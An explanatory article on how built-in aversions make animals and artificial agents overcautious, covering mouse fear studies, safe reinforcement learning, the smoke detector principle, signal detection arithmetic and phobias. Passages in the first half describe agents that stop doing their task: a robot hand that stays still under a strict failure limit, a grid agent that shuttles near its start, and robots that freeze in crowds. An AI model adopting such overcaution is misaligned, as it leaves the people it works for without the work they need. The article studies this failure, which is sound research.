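# Overgeneralized innate aversions: why built-in fear makes animals and artificial agents too cautious

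## What is an innate aversion, and when is caution excessive?

An innate aversion is a tendency to avoid something without ever having been harmed by it. Many animals have such aversions, for example to heights or looming shadows. Engineers build something similar into artificial agents (programs or robots that choose their own actions) through danger signals, penalties for failure and limits on risk. Both are installed aversions, meaning avoidance that comes from evolution or a designer rather than from the individual's own learning. Installed aversions protect against harms that are too severe to learn about by suffering them, but they can also spread to harmless things or grow so strong that an animal stops feeding or an agent stops doing its job.

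Laboratory mice show an innate aversion to dark shapes expanding overhead, even when the shape is a harmless disc on a screen. In *Rapid Innate Defensive Responses of Mice to Looming Visual Stimuli*, Yilmaz and Meister (2013) put mice one at a time into a box with a computer screen over most of its ceiling and an opaque nest in one corner. After ten minutes of plain grey, a black disc appeared overhead and grew from 2 to 20 degrees of visual angle in a quarter of a second, much as an approaching bird of prey would. The first time they saw the disc, most of the ten mice ran for the nest, three of them before it had finished growing, and the others froze. A white expanding disc, a shrinking white disc and a disc that only darkened did not make mice flee within a second, so the trigger is fairly specific. *Visual spatial location influences selection of instinctive behaviours in mouse* (2023)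 reports escapes in 42 of 56 trials with the disc overhead and in 36 of 68 with the disc on a side screen.

In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained an artificial agent, a simulated robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom, to turn a pen to a target position. Dropping the pen counted as a failure, and the training method tried to keep the average number of failures per attempt below a set limit. Each attempt could include at most one drop, so a limit of 0.01 allowed about one drop per hundred attempts. As the researchers lowered the limit, the hand dropped the pen less often but also got worse at turning it. At 0.01, it learned nothing about the task and stayed still.

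Robots that move among people can fail in a related way, known as the freezing robot problem. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) quotes the original definition, in which a crowd becomes so complex that "the planner decides that all forward paths are unsafe" and the robot stops. The paper argues that this is only the extreme case, and that a self-driving car creeping across an intersection has a milder form of the problem. In one experiment it cites, robots did not freeze until crowd density reached 0.55 people per square metre. In another, performance was already three times worse at densities between 0.2 and 0.55.

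Overcaution is a matter of degree. Avoidance is excessive when it does more harm than it prevents, given the true risks. A mouse that runs from the shadow of a cloud gains nothing on that occasion, but it is not overcautious if enough such shadows are cast by hawks.

An aversion can be innate without being present from birth or fixed for life. Albrecht, Ramirez and colleagues (2025), in *Developmental analysis of visually evoked defensive behavior identifies age and sex-specific responses*, showed the looming disc to mice of different ages. Females typically responded in none of the trials shortly after their eyes opened, but in 60 percent at two months. Most mice reduced their responses after one or two harmless exposures, though adult females did so less than males.

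### Pavlovian and instrumental control

Psychologists distinguish Pavlovian control, in which a cue triggers an automatic response based on what it predicts, from instrumental control, in which actions are chosen for their learned consequences. *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* (Mahajan et al., 2025) gives pulling a hand away from a hot stove as an example of Pavlovian control. It also notes that the two can conflict, as when fear pushes toward withdrawal but careful action would bring a larger reward.

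The conflict is easiest to see in conditioned suppression. A rat trained to press a lever for food slows down or stops when it hears a tone that has previously come before electric shocks. Pressing the lever has no effect on the shocks, so stopping only loses the rat its food. The rat stops anyway because the response depends on what the tone predicts, not on whether stopping helps. The cue can be learned, like the tone, or built-in, like the looming disc. Pavlovian responses don't depend on their results, which makes them useful against dangers the animal has never met but also means they can persist where they do no good.

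### The parts of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent can learn from reward and punishment which actions bring the most reward over time. It is roughly a mathematical form of instrumental control. Most of its vocabulary can be illustrated with Island Navigation, a small test world in which an agent crosses a grid of squares to reach a goal without stepping into water.

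The state is the situation the agent is in: the layout of the island and the agent's own position. The actions are moves up, down, left and right. The reward is a number that the agent receives after each action, positive at the goal and strongly negative in the water. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The return is the total reward the agent collects, usually with later rewards counted for less:

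G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the successive rewards, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 percent as much as an immediate one. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that point on. The value of an action in a state is the return the agent can expect after taking that action.

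An agent starts with guesses about the true values, so it cannot be sure which action is best. To improve its guesses it has to explore, which means sometimes trying actions that do not look best. A common method is to act at random with some small probability and otherwise take the action that looks best.

A designer can build an aversion into this scheme as a negative reward, a low starting value for certain actions, a separate limit on failures (as with the robot hand), or a bias away from danger that affects the agent's choices regardless of the values it has learned.

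### Why install an aversion at all?

Exploration only works if the agent survives it. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, observe that nearly all theory of sequential decisions assumes that errors are recoverable. They call irreparable errors catastrophes and give the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a deadly crash by driving more safely afterwards. Mahajan and colleagues trace the same assumption to the use of a single scale of reward. If pain and food are added into one total, later gains can make up for early losses, so an agent can be reckless at first and still do well. But an animal has only one life, and early damage may kill it before the gains arrive.

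A single reward signal can represent death as the end of all reward, but the agent still has to find out which actions lead to death. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduces this difficulty to the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and has no information about which is which. No learning algorithm can do better than guess, because the agent can only find out by taking one of the actions, and it can't undo either.

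An individual can't learn from a mistake that kills it, so information about fatal dangers has to come from somewhere else. A human mentor can provide it, but Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, an algorithm that doesn't ask its mentor constantly is nearly guaranteed to cause a catastrophe. The questions can become rare when the mentor's way of acting is simple enough to learn. Evolution can also provide the information. Over many deaths, a lineage of mice can develop an aversion to predators that no single mouse could learn from being eaten.

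Dorfman, Subach and Scharf (2026), in *A neuro‐behavioural model of neophobia*, describe innate fears as imprecise shortcuts that experience later refines. They argue that an inexperienced animal is safer being wary of all long, slithering creatures than of only one venomous species. This innate protection therefore includes some fear of harmless things.

### The best reward signal may differ from the goal

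How strong should an installed aversion be, and what should it be an aversion to? Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, posed a general version of this question, which they call the search for an optimal reward function. They separate two things that ordinary reinforcement learning runs together. One is fitness, F, which measures what evolution or the designer ultimately cares about. The other is the reward signal, r, from which the agent learns. The optimal reward signal is

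r* = the r that maximizes the average of F(h),

where h is the whole life history that the agent produces when it learns from r, and the average runs over the environments the agent might find itself in, each weighted by its probability.

Making r equal to F, so that the agent is rewarded for exactly what one wants, can work poorly even though it is the obvious choice. Singh and colleagues tested it with a simulated bird that had to find worms at the ends of three short corridors. The bird could not see a worm until it stood on it, and each time it ate one, a new worm appeared at the end of a different corridor. Over lifetimes of 10,000 steps, a bird rewarded only for eating ate 1.1 worms on average, while a bird that moved at random ate 60.5. With the best reward signal the researchers found, the bird ate 408.7. That signal gave most of its weight to doing things the bird had not done recently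 and much less to eating.

The bird rewarded only for eating did badly because it planned as if what it could sense at the moment were all there was to know. It kept expecting food where it had found food before, and got stuck. The better reward signal made up for this limitation in how the bird learned, and Singh and colleagues argue that compensating for such limits is a major function of built-in rewards. An agent with a long enough life, a stable world and a suitable learning method could do well on the simple fitness reward.

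A built-in reward can also encourage too much of a behavior. In a second experiment, the agent had to open boxes to get food, and the best reward signal included a small reward for opening them. With some other reward signals, the agent kept the boxes open more of the time but failed to stop and eat.

Neither experiment involved danger, and both produced something like curiosity rather than fear. Extending these results to aversions is an inference, though a natural one. An agent that cannot survive its first fall from a cliff is limited in much the same sense as the bird, and it may do better with a signal that makes cliff edges unpleasant in advance than with one that registers only the fall.

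The formula also shows how a good aversion can go wrong without being defective. The aversion maximizes an average over environments, but each individual lives in only one of them. A mouse on an island without hawks is worse off for a fear that helps mice elsewhere. Evolution tuned the mouse to past conditions, and a designer tunes an agent to the conditions they expect, but the probabilities can change.

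### Four things that look like overcaution

When an animal or agent avoids something harmless, its behaviour alone is not enough to tell what has gone wrong, or whether anything has. At least four situations produce the same behaviour, and they need different remedies.

The avoidance may be a false alarm that is worth tolerating. A mouse loses a few seconds of feeding when it runs from a cloud's shadow, but it could die if it ignores a hawk, so the best available policy may include fleeing from many harmless shadows. This is not overcaution by the definition above, and making the mouse calmer would leave it worse off.

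Caution can also be excessive because the aversion is tuned to another environment. The mouse under the computer screen, for example, responds in a way that would be sensible in a field but protects it from nothing in a laboratory. The mouse may still learn normally, and the quick adjustment that Albrecht and colleagues saw suggests that mice often do. A robot has the same problem if its designer sets its penalties for a crowded warehouse and then sends it to work in an empty one.

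A third possibility is that a belief about danger is mistaken, but avoidance prevents it from being tested. In the model that Liaw and Plaut study, an agent chooses in each round whether to act or abstain. Abstaining always gives a reward of zero and doesn't reveal what acting would have given. They show that the agent may have no safe strategy. Suppose every situation it meets is very unfamiliar, and the more rounds there are, the more unfamiliar the situations. In a benign world acting always gives a reward of 1, and in a harsh world it brings a loss that grows with the unfamiliarity. The agent can't tell which world it is in until it acts. If it never acts, it gives up a point in every round of the benign world, but if it acts even once, it risks an enormous loss in the harsh one. The agent may therefore be right not to test its belief about the danger, even if that belief is wrong.

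Fear often prevents checking even when the possible harm would be tolerable. Mahajan and colleagues simulated a maze with a reward on the left and a larger one on the right, behind a patch of painful squares. Even after discounting, the right side was slightly better. An agent without a built-in fear response reached the two rewards about equally often. As the researchers increased a constant fear bias, the agent visited the right side less, and its value estimates for the squares leading there shrank. The agent was right that the squares were painful, but it failed to discover that the larger reward was worth the pain.

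Finally, the fault may lie in the learning algorithm. Mani and colleagues trained an agent on four versions of Island Navigation, using a neural network to estimate the value of each action. After early penalties for falling into the water, the network gave low values to every square on the island, safe or not, and the agent ended up shuttling between two or three squares near the start until time ran out. The researchers then gave the agent one more input, the distance from its square to the nearest water. With the same penalties and islands, the network gave low values to squares beside the water and high values to those further inland, and the agent learned to reach the goal. An agent could therefore succeed under these penalties, but the first one had generalized wrongly from them. It then stopped exploring, so the fault in learning also produced an untested belief.

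The motionless robot hand is harder to classify. Mani and colleagues attribute its stillness to early penalties, as on the island. But the training method enforces its limit on drops at every step of learning, and a beginner can hardly practise with a pen while dropping it only once in a hundred tries. On that reading, the limit would suit a skilled hand but not a learner, which makes it closer to an aversion tuned to other conditions. One test would be to train the hand under a loose limit and tighten it afterwards. If the skilled hand could then turn the pen within the strict limit, the limit would be an obstacle only to learning the task.

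## How many false alarms should a good alarm give?

Whether a mouse should run from a shadow depends on how likely the shadow is to be a hawk, what the mouse would lose by running and how much harm running would prevent. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse combined these quantities in what he calls the smoke detector principle. People put up with a smoke detector that goes off over burnt toast because one that stayed silent in a fire would be far worse. Nesse argues that natural selection shaped the body's defences, including fear, pain, cough and vomiting, to give false alarms for the same reason. He and the biologist George Williams first described the idea in their 1994 book *Why We Get Sick*.

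Nesse, in *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* (2005), works out the rule for defences that are all or nothing, such as panicked flight. Suppose the defence costs C each time and completely prevents a harm of size H. Fleeing costs C whether or not the danger is real. Staying costs H if the danger is real and nothing if it isn't, which averages out at p × H, where p is the probability of danger. Fleeing is therefore the cheaper choice whenever

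p > C/H.

Nesse's example is an impala that hears a noise behind a bush, too loud for a mouse but not loud enough to be definitely a lion. If fleeing uses 300 kilocalories and an attack does harm equivalent to losing 300,000 on average, the impala should run whenever the chance of a predator is above 1 in 1,000. Out of 1,000 flights at exactly that probability, 999 will be false alarms.

That figure applies only to noises that just reach the threshold. At that point fleeing has no net benefit, because 1,000 flights use 300,000 kilocalories, which equals the loss from the one attack they prevent. A louder noise is more likely to be a lion, so running from it saves more energy than it uses, on average. So 999 to 1 is the highest ratio of false alarms to real ones that the impala should accept for any single noise, and its overall ratio should be lower.

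Most defences reduce a harm without removing it. H then stands for the reduction in harm. Nesse (2004) offered this version of the rule as his "First Law" in *What's Your Law?*. If running prevented only half of the expected damage, the impala should run only when the chance of a predator was above 1 in 500.

Fever and cough come in degrees, and the best level of each is the one at which a little more would do as much harm as it prevented. No animal hits that level exactly, so it matters which way it errs. Where too little defence is much worse than too much, Nesse expects selection to favour slightly more than the best level. But a very high temperature can cause seizures, which is a reason for fever to err on the low side.

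### A worked example

How many false alarms a good alarm gives overall also depends on how common danger is and how well the available cues distinguish it from safety. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists use to study decisions based on unreliable evidence, provides a way to calculate the number. The figures below are illustrative and don't describe any real animal.

Suppose an animal hears a series of noises, 1 percent of which come from predators. The loudness of predators and the loudness of harmless things both follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with the same spread, but the average predator is 2 standard deviations louder. Missing a predator costs 1,000 times as much as fleeing. The animal should flee from a noise of loudness x if

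f(x | danger) / f(x | safe) > [(1 − π) / π] × [C / (H − C)].

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more typical that loudness is of predators than of harmless things. π, on the right, is the share of noises that come from predators. In this example the right side is 99 × 1/999, or about 0.1, so the animal should flee even from a noise that is nearly ten times more typical of safety than of danger. Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017) give a more general form of the formula in *The erroneous signals of detection theory*.

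For two normal curves whose averages are d standard deviations apart, this puts the threshold at

x = d/2 + ln(0.099)/d,

measured from the average harmless noise. With d = 2 the threshold is −0.16, so the animal runs even from some noises that are quieter than the average harmless one. With d = 3 it is 0.73. The table shows what happens over 10,000 noises, of which 100 come from predators, if each flight costs 1 and each miss costs 1,000.

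| Distance between averages | Rule for fleeing | Harmless noises that cause flight | Predators that cause flight | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Best threshold | 56% | 98.4% | about 7,200 |
| 2 | Threshold halfway between averages | 16% | 84.1% | about 17,500 |
| 3 | Best threshold | 23% | 98.8% | about 3,600 |
| Any | Always flee | 100% | 100% | 10,000 |
| Any | Never flee | 0% | 0% | 100,000 |

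At a distance of 2, the best alarm still sends the animal running from harmless things about 57 times for every flight from a predator. At a distance of 3, the number is about 23.

### Moving the threshold or telling danger from safety

One way to reduce these false alarms is to raise the threshold so that the animal runs only from louder noises, though it will then miss more predators. In the example, a threshold halfway between the averages cuts the false alarm rate from 56 to 16 percent, but the animal misses about ten times as many predators. Its total loss more than doubles and is higher than if it ran from everything.

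The alternative is to discriminate better between danger and safety, which an animal might do with sharper hearing or by attending to a second cue, such as smell. Increasing the distance from 2 to 3 reduces both false alarms and misses and halves the total cost. Psychologists write this distance as d′ ("d-prime") and measure it separately from the threshold. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) gives an example of the threshold changing without d′. People in a condition labelled "Bad" raised more false alarms than a control group, but their d′ did not differ significantly.

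Nesse describes the gain from better discrimination as small, but his figures imply a large drop in false alarms. In one of his calculations, 10 percent of cues come from real dangers and a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a response. Doubling d′, the measure of discrimination, from 2 to 4 lowers the share of responses that are false alarms only from 89 to 65 percent. Nesse writes that the share of harmless cues that trigger a response stays the same, but the 65 percent figure implies that it falls from 91 to about 21 percent. Misses rise slightly in this case, from 0.04 to 0.07 percent of dangers, because the best threshold rises, so that the extra accuracy reduces false alarms instead of misses.

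One reason animals don't evolve better discrimination is that it takes a lot of energy. A blowfly's retina alone uses 8 percent of the fly's energy, according to work cited in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* (Turner, Morgan and Griffiths, 2024). In that paper's model, an animal's threshold and its discrimination evolve together, and better discrimination uses more energy. The best level of discrimination rises with the combined harm from both kinds of error, while the best bias depends on how harmful one error is relative to the other. A deadlier predator increases both the best level of discrimination and the best bias toward fleeing, which may explain why animals with excellent senses still flee on weak evidence.

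Real fire detectors face the same trade-off. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) reports tests of two small neural networks that look for flames and smoke in pictures. When the researchers set the thresholds to miss no more than 5 percent of fires on average, the false alarm rate was between 1.2 and 3.0 percent. With a target of 1 percent, it reached 19.1 percent for one network and 21.9 percent for the other under the worst of three scoring rules, which ignored small detections. Some of the hardest pictures contained only a distant fire or a thin plume, so the rule excluded the detections that would have identified them, and the threshold had to drop almost to zero to catch them.

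### What happens if the harm is infinitely bad?

The threshold C/H shrinks as the harm grows, so the best alarm gives more false alarms. In the worked example with a distance of 2, it responds to 56 percent of harmless noises when a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a flight, 90 percent at 10,000 times, and over 99 percent at 100,000 times. Better discrimination delays this rise but doesn't prevent it. With a distance of 3, the figures are 23, 52 and 79 percent.

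If H is infinite, C/H is zero and any chance of danger justifies fleeing. Since no noise is certain to be harmless, the animal flees from all of them and never eats. Nesse calls his principle a restatement of Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward should outweigh any finite loss, and it has the same weakness. An animal that never eats also dies, and if starvation counts as infinitely bad too, both choices carry some chance of an infinite loss and the formula can't be used to rank them. It makes more sense to compare the chances of dying in each way, which requires treating death as a very large but finite harm that the animal can trade against other harms.

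*Removable Defects* (2026) applies the same reasoning to artificial agents that must decide whether to act or to hand a task to someone else. As the stakes rise, the best threshold for handing over shifts "toward paranoia", and the paper argues that designers should be able to adjust it when the consequences of errors change. Its analysis of detection is more encouraging. To survive fatal events of severity L, an agent must keep its miss rate down to roughly 1/L, but the resources needed for such a detector grow only with the logarithm of L, so each tenfold rise in the stakes adds about the same amount. This depends on training the detector on examples of catastrophes, which a well-run system stops producing.

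### Error management theory

In 2000, the psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss made a related argument about human judgement, called error management theory. As *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) describes it, where one mistake harmed our ancestors more than the opposite mistake, selection favoured a bias toward the less harmful one. Mistaking a stick for a snake is the familiar example. The theory's original case was men's tendency to see sexual interest in women who are only being friendly. According to *The Relationship Between Men's Self-Perceived Attractiveness and Ratings of Women's Sexual Intent*, the proposed explanation is that missing an opportunity reduced men's reproductive success more than making a mistaken advance did.

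It's not obvious that beliefs should be distorted just because one kind of error does more harm than another. *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* separates beliefs that go beyond the evidence from choices that turn out wrong. The smoke detector principle requires only the wrong choices. An impala could correctly estimate the chance of a lion at 1 in 500 and still be right to run. Likewise, a person who avoids something harmless may be judging the chance of harm correctly and giving great weight to how bad the harm would be.

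### When is it best to hesitate?

Animals also hesitate: a rat that has received shocks along with its food will often still go to the food, but later. Bach (2015), in *Anxiety-Like Behavioural Inhibition Is Normative under Environmental Threat-Reward Correlations*, showed mathematically that waiting can be the best policy if the danger fades faster than the reward, even though the food may disappear in the meantime. This might happen if a predator watches a feeding place when food appears and then loses interest.

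Suppose the chance that the food is still there halves every four seconds, while the chance of an attack halves every second. If the expected loss from going at once is twice the value of the food, going at once does more harm than good on average. Waiting four seconds halves the expected value of the food but cuts the expected loss to a sixteenth, so going becomes worthwhile, and four seconds is the best time to wait. If the expected loss at the start only equals the value of the food, the best wait is about 2.7 seconds. Bach proved that, under these conditions, a larger or more likely loss calls for a longer delay.

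He then used a computer game to test whether people behave this way. Players left a safe square to collect tokens while a "predator" slept nearby. If it woke while they were outside, they lost all their tokens from that round. Three predators, which players could tell apart by colour, had a 10, 20 or 30 percent chance of waking during a tenth of a second outside. That chance stayed constant, so waiting did not make players safer. Tokens also disappeared after 1.25 seconds on average, so the best policy was to go immediately or not at all.

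Players nevertheless waited longer when the predator was more dangerous and when they had more tokens to lose. The need to gather information or make a hard decision doesn't explain the delay, because players had nothing to learn by waiting and could decide whether to go before each token appeared. The pattern held in all four experiments, each with about 20 people. One experiment replaced the predator with a virtual lever and bursts of static. Players still slowed down as the risk rose, but their average delay was 501 milliseconds instead of 576.

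People's general tendency to be anxious predicted how the threat and the potential loss affected their delays, but how anxious they felt that day did not. Bach interprets the delay as the right response if people assume that danger fades with time. That assumption was false in the game, so the hesitation there was caution suited to another environment. Bach acknowledges that his model's fit to the data doesn't prove that players made this assumption, and he can't exclude an automatic Pavlovian influence. In a follow-up, *The Cognitive Architecture of Anxiety-Like Behavioral Inhibition*, people hesitated less when waiting made the threat more likely, so they were adjusting the delay at least partly according to its consequences.

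### Where the smoke detector principle can mislead

A false alarm that does an animal little harm once may do it severe harm if repeated all day. Nesse illustrates this with the ban on parking beside fire hydrants. The chance that a fire engine will need a given hydrant on a given day is less than 1 in 100,000, and he suspects that the lost parking adds up to far more than the ban is worth. He proposes putting in parking meters and giving the money to the fire department.

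Trimmer and colleagues modelled a forager that uses one unit of its reserves in each time step and gains two if it feeds. It dies if it feeds while a predator is present or if its reserves run out, and it can reproduce once it has ten units. As the chance of a predator rose from 5 to 20 percent per step, the best policy was to require stronger evidence before fleeing, because fleeing only postponed the meal to an equally dangerous time, when the forager would be hungrier. The standard formula predicts the opposite, that the forager should flee more readily as predators become more common.

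The reversal depends on the danger lasting. If a dangerous period is likely to end soon, hiding until it passes makes sense again. When the model included a small risk of death from other causes, the forager's wariness first rose with the number of predators and then fell. Trimmer and colleagues cite some evidence for the effect in real animals, an experiment in which cichlid fish from a high-risk background responded less intensely to alarm cues. These results don't refute the rule p > C/H for a single decision, but they mean that C, what the animal loses by running, varies with how hungry it is and how often it will have to run again.

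It is also hard to measure how much harm an attack or a flight does. Nesse first assumed that an attack does 1,000 times as much harm as a flight. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, used a ratio of 100, which means that 99 in 100 alarms at the threshold are false. Nesse, in *Anxiety Disorders in Evolutionary Perspective* (2022), went back to 1,000. All of these ratios are illustrations. Counting only calories also leaves out much of the harm. *Fear of Predators Suppresses Neurogenesis in the Brains of Wild Songbirds* reports, in a study of 12 chickadees, that fear reduces the formation of new brain cells.

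Errors of this size matter. In the worked example with a distance of 2, suppose each flight does ten times as much harm as assumed. The best threshold is then halfway between the averages, and the animal should flee from 16 percent of harmless noises instead of 56. If it kept the old threshold, the total harm would be about 80 percent higher than necessary. Almost any rate of false alarms is ideal for some balance between the harm of fleeing and the harm of missing a danger, so a high rate can't by itself show that an alarm is well set. Nesse wrote in 2005 that he could find no data on how the cues for danger and safety are distributed in any biological defence. In 2022 he added that it is hard to tell what level of anxiety would be best without data linking anxiety to fitness in ancestral environments.

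Even with the right estimates of the harm from each kind of error, the principle would explain why everyone has false alarms, but not why fear disables only a minority of people. Meacham and Bergstrom (2016) raise this objection in *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience*. By common estimates, about 15 percent of people have an anxiety disorder at some point in their lives. A single best threshold for the whole population would not produce that minority. Meacham and Bergstrom suggest that the difference comes from what individuals learn, since early bad luck can make a person stop testing whether a danger is real. Nesse attributes most of the vulnerability to chance variation in genes, development and experience, which leaves some people with far too much anxiety and others, who rarely ask for treatment, with far too little.

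## Which fears are built in, and how do they become phobias?

Some fears need no experience. Mice run from an expanding disc the first time they see one, and young rats fear the smell of fox urine. Other fears, such as monkeys' fear of snakes, have to be learned but are learned unusually easily. Human phobias seem to draw on both innate responses and this readiness to learn.

### The fear of heights in mice

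Laboratory mice fear heights even if they have never had a bad fall. In *A non-image-forming visual circuit mediates the innate fear of heights*, Shang, Xie and colleagues (2024) put mice on an open platform 20 centimetres square and 30 centimetres high. The mice crept to the edge, stretched their heads over it and drew back. After doing this several times, they stood trembling. They did not tremble on a walled platform of the same height, even when the walls were transparent. Their fear increased with height up to about 20 centimetres and then levelled off, but in the dark it did not change with height. Damage to the balance organs of the inner ear didn't reduce the fear, which is evidence against an older theory that fear of heights comes from a mismatch between vision and balance.

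To find the circuit responsible, the researchers looked for brain cells that became active at a height, then silenced some of them. They used a virus to make selected cells sensitive to a drug that temporarily switched them off. Mice without a working primary visual cortex, which the brain needs for detailed vision, were as frightened as other mice. But when the researchers silenced the ventral lateral geniculate nucleus, a small region that receives signals directly from the eye, the mice explored the edge more and trembled less.

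This region sends fibres to the periaqueductal grey, a part of the midbrain that drives defensive behaviour. Silencing the relevant part of the periaqueductal grey stopped most mice from drawing back from the edge, and they kept going until they fell off or were hanging from it. Blocking only the connection between the two regions also reduced the fear of heights, but it did not change the mice's learned fear of a place where they had received shocks. Innate and learned fears can therefore depend on different connections.

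Two innate fears can rely on different brain circuits even when both are triggered by sight. A pathway through the superior colliculus, a visual region, helps make mice freeze when a disc looms overhead. Silencing that pathway made mice more afraid of heights, as did silencing part of the amygdala, which is often described as the brain's fear centre. Silencing the amygdala's main output region had no effect. Shang and colleagues point out that the two dangers call for different movements, since a mouse at the edge of a drop must control its body carefully and could die if it bolted.

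### Why innate fears start out broad

Dorfman and colleagues give the example of an innate fear of all long, slithering creatures in a model of neophobia, the fear of new things. They argue that nothing is completely new to an animal, because its brain compares whatever it meets with past experiences and innate fears. They picture a map on which similar things lie close together. Each innate fear covers a wide patch of the map, and the animal is wary of anything inside it. Harmless encounters shrink the patches, while bad experiences add new ones or enlarge existing ones.

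Fears shrink through extinction, in which an animal learns that something it fears is no longer followed by harm. The old fear remains and competes with the new memory of safety, so it can come back.

In *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*, Ohman and Mineka (2001) argue that genes can handle dangers that stay the same for very long periods, but that many predators change from place to place and over time, which makes a precise fear of them hard to build in. Some predators also specialize in one kind of prey, and other animals that avoid them lose feeding opportunities without becoming safer. An animal can learn these details later, as long as a broad fear protects it in the meantime.

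Some of the variation in wariness is inherited. Dorfman and colleagues describe studies in which domesticated rats and birds were less afraid of new things than wild ones raised in the same captive conditions. They attribute the difference to fewer or weaker innate fears in the domesticated animals, which is plausible for populations that have lived without predators for generations.

But harmless experience doesn't always narrow a fear. When Shang and colleagues put mice back on the high platform two days later, the mice moved less, stayed further from the edge and trembled for longer than the first time. The effect appeared even when the platform was a different colour and in different surroundings, and in another test it was still present after 30 days. No mouse had fallen during the first visit, but half an hour on a platform with no easy way down may have been a bad experience in itself.

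### From common fears to phobias

A specific phobia is an intense, lasting fear of a particular object or situation that is out of proportion to the danger and causes serious distress or disrupts daily life. Psychiatrists generally require the fear to have lasted about six months. Overcaution is defined similarly, except that the avoidance, rather than the fear, is out of proportion to the danger. In surveys across 22 countries, 7.4 percent of people had had a specific phobia at some time in their lives, and 5.5 percent had had one in the past year. The past-year figure for the United States is higher, at 9.1 percent, and American women are about twice as likely as men to have a specific phobia.

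Common phobias include fears of snakes, spiders, dogs, heights, storms, enclosed spaces, blood and needles. Few people have phobias of hammers or electrical outlets, though many have hurt themselves with them. Ohman and Mineka cite three studies, of 69 patients in London, 88 in Sri Lanka and 49 in Scotland, in which raters judged how dangerous the object of each phobia would have been to people before modern technology. On a scale from 1 to 5, most of the phobias scored 4 or 5. Hindsight can easily bias such ratings, because raters who know that people fear spiders may find it easy to think of reasons for the fear.

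The psychologist Martin Seligman proposed an explanation for this pattern in 1971. *Phobias and Preparedness* (reprinted as Seligman, 2016) contrasts phobias with fears that psychologists produced in the laboratory by pairing a neutral cue with a shock. Laboratory fears faded quickly once the shocks stopped, but phobias persist. Psychologists also believed they could attach fear to almost any cue, whereas phobias concern a limited set of things. Phobias often begin after a single experience and are hard to reason away. Seligman's theory of preparedness attributes these differences to evolution, which has made primates quick to connect certain things with danger.

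An experiment on rats had already shown that animals learn some connections more easily than others. In 1966, the psychologists John Garcia and Robert Koelling let rats drink sweetened water while a light flashed and a noise sounded. Rats that then became sick avoided the sweet taste but not the light and noise, while rats that received shocks avoided the light and noise but not the taste. Psychologists call this a selective association. Each cue worked better than the other with one kind of harm, so the results can't be explained by one cue being easier to notice.

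Ohman and Mineka developed preparedness into the theory of a fear module, a partly independent brain system that evolved to deal with threats to life. They give it four features. It is selective, responding most readily to things that endangered our ancestors. It is automatic, so a snake can trigger it before a person consciously notices the snake. Once active, it is hard to stop by reasoning, which would explain why people with phobias often know their fear is excessive but can't control it. It also has its own circuit, centred on the amygdala.

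Mice's fear of heights partly fits this description, because it responds to a specific danger and works without the primary visual cortex. But it doesn't need the amygdala, so a single module centred there can't account for every innate fear, at least in mice.

### Monkeys that learned fear from videotapes

Wild-born rhesus monkeys are terrified of snakes, while most laboratory-born ones are not. Ohman and Mineka reason that the wild monkeys probably learned the fear by watching others, since few would have survived a cobra attack. In earlier experiments by Mineka's group, laboratory monkeys that watched wild-born ones react to snakes reached their full level of fear after eight minutes of exposure and were still afraid three months later.

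In *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, Cook and Mineka (1989) tested whether monkeys would learn to fear anything in this way. They filmed two monkeys reacting with fear to a live snake and a very large toy one, then edited the film so that the monkeys appeared to be reacting either to smaller toy snakes or to silk flowers. The filmed monkeys behaved identically in both versions, so their behaviour could not make one version more frightening than the other.

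Twenty-two laboratory-reared monkeys that had never seen a snake or a flower each watched one of the two film versions in 12 sessions over three to four weeks. Each session included 12 one-minute scenes of fear, mixed with short scenes in which the filmed monkeys calmly reached over wooden blocks. Before and after this training, the researchers put food behind an open box and timed how long each monkey took to reach over whatever was inside. They also counted signs of distress, such as grimacing or retreating to the back of the cage.

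Both groups reached quickly before the training. Afterward, the monkeys that had watched others react fearfully to snakes took much longer to reach over toy snakes than over blocks and showed more distress. The monkeys that had watched others react fearfully to flowers still reached over flowers as quickly as over blocks.

A second experiment, with 20 monkeys, used a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit, and this time both toys appeared in every film. One group saw a monkey react fearfully to the crocodile and calmly to the rabbit, and the other group saw the reverse. The first group came to fear the crocodile, but the second group feared neither toy. This result helps rule out the idea that watching a frightened monkey simply triggers a ready-made fear of crocodiles. If it did, both groups would have come to fear the crocodile, because both saw a crocodile and a frightened monkey.

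In a related experiment that Cook and Mineka describe, monkeys learned to use flowers as a signal for food about as quickly as they learned to use toy snakes. This suggests that the monkeys didn't ignore the flowers in the fear experiment just because they found them dull. Flowers worked as a signal for food but not for fear, a pattern much like the one Garcia and Koelling found.

The experiments have some weaknesses. The groups were small, and the last test came only two to five days after training. Cook and Mineka also tested the first set of monkeys in a different apparatus, where some results fell just short of statistical significance. They acknowledge that there is little direct evidence that crocodiles preyed on rhesus monkeys, so the fear of crocodiles may be a fear of snakes that extends to other reptiles.

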